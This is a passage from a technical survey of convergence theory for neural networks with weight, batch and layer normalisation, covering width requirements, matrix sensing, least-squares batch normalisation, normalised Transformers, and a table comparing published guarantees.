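Similar bounds for un-normalised networks grow exponentially with depth unless the initial weights have a suitable variance. Here they grow polynomially for all weights, because m unit vectors with a factor of 1/√m cannot lengthen the signal. But when the directions are random, the same scaling shortens the signal by a factor of about √m (32 for 1,000 units) at every hidden layer after the first, because the projection of z onto a random unit vector in m dimensions has only about 1/m of z's squared length. The gradients shrink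 as well, which matters for the convergence theorem.

### A convergence condition that depends on the gradient

The loss ℒ in this theorem is the average squared error. Its curvature along a unit direction p has two parts. One comes from the network's gradients and is never negative. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at least (p·∇ℒ)²/(2ℒ). The other comes from the Hessian and may be negative. If the cosine of the angle between p and ∇ℒ is at least c in absolute value, the curvature is therefore at least

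A = (c²/2) · ‖∇ℒ‖²/ℒ − C L³ / (√m · min(ℓ, ℓ²)),

apart from factors that depend on how far the weights may move.

When A is positive, the loss curves upwards in these directions, like a convex function. Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues show that a gradient descent step of size 1/B, where B is an upper bound on the curvature, then multiplies the excess loss by at most

1 − (A/B)(1 − γ).

The excess loss is the loss minus the lowest loss attainable while v stays in its allowed region. The number γ is the fraction of the excess loss that would remain at the best nearby point in the allowed directions.

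The theorem assumes that A is positive at every step. In the proofs for un-normalised networks, the kernel guarantees this because ‖∇ℒ‖²/ℒ is at least 4λ/n, where λ is the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues prove no such lower bound. They also assume that v stays in its region but let the hidden weights move freely, so the result is not limited to lazy training. The lowest loss in that region need not be zero.

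Since A, B and γ change from step to step, the theorem does not bound the number of steps needed. It also does not guarantee that the excess loss converges to zero, because infinitely many factors below one can have a positive product. For example, the infinite product (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)⋯ equals ½.

The ratio ‖∇ℒ‖²/ℒ depends on the width, so solving A > 0 for m does not directly give a width requirement. For two hidden layers with random directions and m at least d, the ratio is at most of order (1 + 1/ℓ²)/(dm) by the scaling above. A can then be positive only if ℓ is at least of order d√m. In the running example with 1,000 units per layer, the weight vectors would need a length of about 1,600, ignoring constants. This calculation follows from the paper's definitions and applies only to the start of training. With vectors that long, the hidden directions hardly turn, so training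 changes little besides v. The large-α bound of Dukler and colleagues relies on the same effect.

Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues ran experiments on tanh networks with two hidden layers, using mini-batches of 512 images instead of full gradient descent. They compared widths of 1,024 and 2,048 on CIFAR-10, and 512 and 1,024 on MNIST. The shortest weight vectors grew very slowly. On CIFAR-10, ‖∇ℒ‖²/ℒ began to fall after about 75 passes over the data, and the loss then fell more slowly. At the two points where both networks had the same ratio, the wider one trained faster afterwards. It also had the larger ℓ, as the theory predicts, but width and ℓ changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

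These experiments track the two quantities used to calculate A, but not A itself. The initial weights on CIFAR-10 were drawn uniformly between −0.5/√m and 0.5/√m, so the weight vectors in the second hidden layer start with a length of about 0.29. For inputs of length one, the calculation above then gives a negative A at the start of training.

### Matrix sensing: faster training with extra rank

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Benefits of Weight Normalization for Overparameterized Matrix Sensing*, prove that a normalised method is faster than plain gradient descent on a different problem. The task is to recover an unknown symmetric q-by-q matrix A*, with no negative eigenvalues and a low rank k, from n linear measurements y_i = Tr(M_i A*) with known matrices M_i. Without normalisation, gradient descent searches for a q-by-p matrix Y such that YYᵀ equals A*. Over-parametrisation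 here means that p is larger than k, which is useful when the true rank is unknown.

Extra columns slow plain gradient descent down. When p = k, the error falls geometrically. When p exceeds k, Xiong and colleagues showed in 2024 that the error can fall no faster than 1/t after t steps, even with unlimited measurements. The case of a single number y whose square should be zero shows why. With loss ¼(y²)², gradient flow gives dy/dt = −y³, so the error e = y² obeys de/dt = −2e². Starting from 1, e takes about 500,000 units of time to reach 10⁻⁶.

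Wei and colleagues replace YYᵀ with XΘXᵀ, where X has p orthonormal columns that give the directions and Θ is a symmetric p-by-p matrix that gives the magnitudes. They train Θ by ordinary gradient descent and X by Riemannian gradient descent, which takes a step tangent to the set of matrices with orthonormal columns and then maps the result back onto the set.

From a random start, training has two phases. During the first, the weights may pass several saddle points. In the second, each step multiplies the error bound by

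1 − C (p − k)⁴ / (c⁴ q² p² k),

where c is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of A*. The table evaluates both phases for q = 50, k = 5 and c = 1, without constants.

| Trained rank p | Bound on the first phase | Steps to reduce the error by a factor of e afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 × 10¹¹ steps | 450,000 |
| 10 | 4 × 10⁶ steps | 2,000 |

The upper bounds for the normalised method therefore suggest that extra rank helps it. At p = k, the formula does not guarantee any progress.

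Whether normalisation causes the speedup is less clear, because in the example with one number the whole gain comes from removing a square. Weight normalisation writes y = g u with u = ±1, so the error is g², which obeys the same slow equation as before. Wei and colleagues also merge the squared magnitudes into a single matrix Θ, which may have negative eigenvalues. In the example, this replaces g² with a number θ. The loss is then ¼θ², with dθ/dt = −θ/2, and the error reaches 10⁻⁶ in about 28 units of time.

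The problem also differs from fitting n arbitrary targets with a wide network. The measurements come from a low-rank matrix that the model can represent exactly, and p is the number of columns beyond the true rank, not the number of parameters beyond the number of examples. The theorem requires far more data than parameters. For Gaussian M_i, q = 50, k = 5 and p = 10, it requires about 8 × 10¹³ measurements, ignoring constants. A symmetric 50-by-50 matrix has only 1,275 distinct entries, so 1,275 independent measurements would determine it by linear algebra. Plain gradient descent also reaches the solution eventually, so the comparison is about speed and does not establish the minimum width that works.

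### Batch normalisation in least squares

The clearest results on batch normalisation remove the hidden layer altogether. Cai, Li and Shen (2019), in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Effect of Batch Normalization on Gradient Descent*, study linear regression with the prediction

a w·x / √(wᵀSw),

where S is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which have mean zero, and a is a trainable scale. The loss is an average over the whole distribution, so there is no noise from small batches.

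Ordinary gradient descent on this problem diverges if the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of S. With batch normalisation, Cai and colleagues prove that it converges to a stationary point for every positive step size η for w, as long as the step size for a is at most 1. If the step size for a equals 1, it converges to a global minimum from almost every starting point.

The proof uses the fact that the effective step size, η/‖w‖², shrinks as ‖w‖ grows. With ‖w‖ = 1 and η = 100, the first steps may be far too large, but they lengthen w. Once ‖w‖ reaches 1,000, the effective step size is only 10⁻⁴. The length eventually stops growing because sufficiently small steps lead to convergence.

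Convergence is linear under mild conditions and can be faster than with the best step size for ordinary gradient descent. Any multiple of the least-squares solution u gives the right direction, so errors along u do not matter. Near a solution, the matrix

S* = S − S u uᵀS / (uᵀSu)

governs the speed in place of S. Suppose S is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and u = (1, 1). The best step size for ordinary gradient descent reduces the error by only 2% per step, because the two eigenvalues differ so much. S* has just one nonzero eigenvalue, 1.98, so no such imbalance remains. With more dimensions the gain is usually smaller, because normalisation removes only one direction.

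Kohler and colleagues had earlier proved linear convergence for batch normalisation with step sizes that change during training. Cai and colleagues object that the changing step sizes explain nearly all of that speed. If one can choose the effective step size at every step, linear convergence follows immediately, and the best guaranteed rate is the same as without normalisation. Their own theorem therefore keeps the step size constant. It gives no width requirement, since the model has no hidden units and the problem is non-convex only because of normalisation.

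### Automatic tuning and smoother losses

Arora, Li and Lyu (2019) consider general losses with batch normalisation in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*. According to Cai and colleagues, they prove that the norm of the gradient falls like 1/√t after t steps if the gradient changes at a bounded rate. Ordinary gradient descent achieves the same rate on non-convex losses, but only with a tuned step size. With normalisation, the growth of the weights tunes the step size automatically. The result guarantees a small gradient but not a small loss, because training could stop near a stationary point where the loss is high. It therefore gives no width at which the training loss must reach zero.

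*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) studies how sensitive a normalised network is to changes in its weights or inputs. It measures sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a small change. If batch normalisation divides every signal by a standard deviation of 10, ten such layers reduce the sensitivity by a factor of 10¹⁰. Than concludes that as the number of normalisation layers grows, the loss becomes exponentially smoother and gradient methods exponentially faster.

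This argument requires signals with a large variance. If the standard deviation is 0.1, normalisation magnifies changes tenfold. Smoothness also does not alone determine how fast gradient descent converges. Dividing the output by a constant makes the loss smoother but does not reduce the number of steps, because the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest stays the same.

*Demystifying Batch Normalization in ReLU Networks* derives convex problems that are exactly equivalent to the non-convex problem of training ReLU networks with batch normalisation and weight decay. A convex solver can solve them in polynomial time. This guarantee does not extend to gradient descent on the original network. According to the paper, gradient descent favours particular solutions.

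### A guarantee from training only the last layer

*A Recipe for Global Convergence Guarantee in Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Sun, 2021) gives a width condition for deep networks that may include batch normalisation, using a modified training algorithm. The algorithm first trains the network with any standard method for a chosen number of steps. It then adds a little Gaussian noise to all the hidden weights and trains only the last layer.

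With the squared or logistic loss, the second phase is a convex problem. It can match any n targets if the outputs of the last hidden layer, together with a constant for the bias, form a matrix of rank n. After t steps of the second phase, the loss is within

K R²/(2t)

of its lowest possible value, where K measures the curvature of the last-layer problem and R is the distance from the last layer's weights to the nearest optimum.

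The random noise makes the rank n with probability one. As in the proof for Transformers with one wide block, it is enough to find one choice of hidden weights that gives rank n, because the determinant used to test the rank is an analytic function of those weights. The determinant remains analytic with batch normalisation because the small constant added to the variance prevents division by zero.

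Kawaguchi and Sun prove that such weights exist for fully connected softplus networks with at least two hidden layers if the last hidden layer has at least n units and each earlier one has at least the smaller of d and n. In the running example, a layer of 50 units followed by one of 1,000 is enough. They have no such proof for a convolutional network with batch normalisation, so they checked the rank numerically. They added a layer of 1.1n units (55,000 for CIFAR-10) to an 18-layer ResNet and found rank n at one random draw of the weights for each data set.

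Training can still be slow when the feature matrix has full rank, because R can be very large if some features are nearly linear combinations of others. With the squared loss, R can be as large as the length of the residual divided by the smallest singular value of the feature matrix. In the experiments, the second phase lowered the training loss further. The test error on CIFAR-10 was 13.57%, compared with 13.99% for the standard algorithm. When the training data included altered copies of the images, it was 6.84%, compared with 7.01%.

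The width of n comes from the last layer, not from batch normalisation. Nguyen's proof for un-normalised networks uses the same kind of features, but it trains all layers together and needs special initial weights for n units to suffice. Kawaguchi and Sun train the hidden layers freely in the first phase, then freeze them.

### What layer normalisation can represent

Layer normalisation is nonlinear because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the input, so researchers have asked whether it could replace activations such as ReLU. *Parallel Layer Normalization for Universal Approximation* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 result showing that networks with only three units per layer, and no nonlinearity except layer normalisation, can classify n examples with any labels. The number of layers has to grow in proportion to n.

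Extra width cannot replace the depth. Ni and colleagues prove that a network with a single layer normalisation between two linear layers cannot approximate cos(πx) with an error below 1, however wide it is. For a one-dimensional input, such a network always has the form

b + (p + qx)/√(A + Bx + Cx²).

The numerator of the output's derivative is linear in x because the quadratic terms cancel. The output therefore has at most one turning point, except in the special case where it is a single jump. It would need at least two to follow cos(πx) from 0 to 3 with the right signs.

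Splitting the layer into small groups and normalising each group separately removes this limit. A group of three units can reproduce the smooth S-shaped activation x/√(x² + 1), and a group of two can reproduce a step. Networks with enough groups can therefore approximate any continuous function. A network with 501 groups can achieve an error below 0.01 for any function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 10.

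Most practical networks use layer normalisation with an ordinary activation. *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* (2026) shows that this reduces expressive power only slightly. One construction adds 2r units with constant outputs to a network of width N, half with one value and half with another, and the network keeps its approximation rate. When r is large, these units determine nearly all of the mean and variance, so the normalisation is the same for every input up to an error of order 1/r. For some other activations, two extra units are enough.

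These results, like the fit with 84 ReLU units in the running example, show only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent finds them.

### Transformers with layer normalisation

*Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (Wu, Zhang and Cao, 2026) gives a complete description of training for one special Transformer with normalisation. The network is trained to find the leading principal component of a data matrix X, the direction along which the data vary most. It applies the same attention layer L times. Its attention is linear, without the usual softmax, and its normalisation divides each token by its length without subtracting a mean.

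The power method solves this task by repeatedly multiplying a vector by XXᵀ and rescaling it. If the largest eigenvalue is twice the next, five multiplications increase the leading component 32-fold relative to the second. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the expected loss trains each layer to perform one step of this method. From a specially chosen initialisation, two numbers describe all the weights throughout training, and both grow in proportion to t^(1/4). Layer normalisation keeps the output bounded even though the weights grow without limit.

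The loss approaches its limit at a rate of 1/√t, but the limit is positive, because L steps of the power method leave some error. The theorem requires at least three dimensions and a small enough step size, but no particular width. Its loss is an average over a distribution of inputs rather than the error in fitting n fixed targets.

Without normalisation, a linear-attention network cannot learn the power method exactly, even when trained to imitate each step. Each layer computes a polynomial in its inputs, and dividing by a vector's length is not a polynomial operation. Layer normalisation therefore has an advantage, but the task favours it because the power method includes the same rescaling.

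Other work examines how the position of normalisation affects deep Transformers. The common Pre-LN design applies layer normalisation to the input of each attention or feedforward module. Peri-LN also normalises each module's output. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average size of the hidden signals in a Peri-LN network grows at most linearly with the number of blocks. If the learned scales are at most 1 and the shifts are zero, 50 blocks add at most 100 to this average.

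For Pre-LN with weight decay, Kan and colleagues give an upper bound that grows exponentially with depth, and without weight decay the optimal solution can be arbitrarily large. However, if the weights have a fixed bound, the growth is again at most linear, because Pre-LN bounds the size of each module's input and therefore how much the module can add. Kan and colleagues analyse the structure of an optimal network and how gradients pass through it, but do not prove that training converges.

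*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* comes closest to giving a width condition for ordinary gradient descent with layer normalisation. For Pre-LN Transformers, it requires more than nd hidden units in one feedforward block. The same width is enough for the corresponding block without normalisation, so layer normalisation does not lower the requirement. In both cases the theorem guarantees only a small gradient, not zero loss.

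Normalisation can weaken the guarantee by forcing smaller steps. The allowed step size depends on how quickly the gradients can change, and layer normalisation can magnify a small change by up to 1/ε, where ε² is the constant added to the variance. With the common value ε² = 10⁻⁵, this factor is about 316. Ten such layers in a row could magnify the change by 10²⁵ in the worst case. The paper's estimate that the step size need not shrink with width treats ε as a constant. The paper also lists batch normalisation among the blocks it covers, but its equations process each example separately, so as written they do not include statistics taken over several examples.

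### The missing width bound

The table lists the convergence results for normalised models.

| Work | Model and algorithm | What the theorem guarantees | Width requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues | deep network with weight normalisation, gradient descent | the excess loss falls while the gradient is large enough | none explicit |
| Wei and colleagues | matrix sensing, Riemannian gradient descent | linear convergence to the true matrix | extra rank instead of width |
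| Cai and colleagues | least squares with batch normalisation, gradient descent | convergence for any step size for w | no hidden layer |
| Arora, Li and Lyu | general loss with batch normalisation, gradient descent | a gradient of order 1/√t | none |
| Kawaguchi and Sun | deep network, two-phase training | the lowest possible loss, at a rate of 1/t | n units in the last hidden layer |
| *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* | Transformer with layer normalisation, gradient descent | a point with a small gradient | more than nd units in one block |
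| Wu and colleagues | looped linear Transformer with layer normalisation, gradient descent | a positive limiting loss | none |

No published theorem seems to give a finite width at which ordinary gradient descent brings a network with batch or layer normalisation to zero training loss. Even the infinite-width theory is mostly about other questions. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) shows that a single layer normalisation keeps the diagonal of the tangent kernel bounded for all inputs, while in the un-normalised ReLU network it grows with the square of the input's Euclidean norm. This limits the predictions of an infinitely wide trained network far from its data, but doesn't give a width requirement for finite networks.

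For two-layer networks, it is possible to work out what such a bound would probably look like. The following calculations are sketches, not theorems.

Suppose batch normalisation acts on the inputs to the hidden units and uses the mean x̄ and covariance S of all n examples. Both stay fixed during training because the inputs to the first layer do not change. If S is invertible, unit k receives the same input as a weight-normalised unit with length g_k and direction S^(1/2)v_k on the transformed example S^(−1/2)(x − x̄). Batch normalisation therefore gives the same functions as weight normalisation on data that has been centred and whitened, so that its variance is equal in all directions. Gradient descent still updates v_k in the original coordinates, so the direction kernel differs from that of weight normalisation on the whitened data, but the length kernel is the same. The proofs of Dukler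 and colleagues should carry over after an adjustment for examples of unequal length, with constants that depend on the eigenvalues of S.

Such a bound could improve on the one for raw data, because centring removes a common direction that makes the inputs nearly parallel. But one could instead centre and whiten the data once before training and use an un-normalised network. The calculation also fails in deeper layers and for small batches, where x̄ and S keep changing.

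Layer normalisation makes even less difference in a wide two-layer network. For an input of length one and standard normal weights, the m numbers w_k·x have mean zero and standard deviation one, each to within about 1/√m. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation therefore leaves them almost unchanged. The gradient gains extra terms because both statistics depend on the weights, but these terms also shrink like 1/√m. As the width grows, the tangent kernel approaches that of the un-normalised network, with the same λ0 (0.1 in the running example). A proof based on lazy training therefore could not use a larger eigenvalue to lower the required width.
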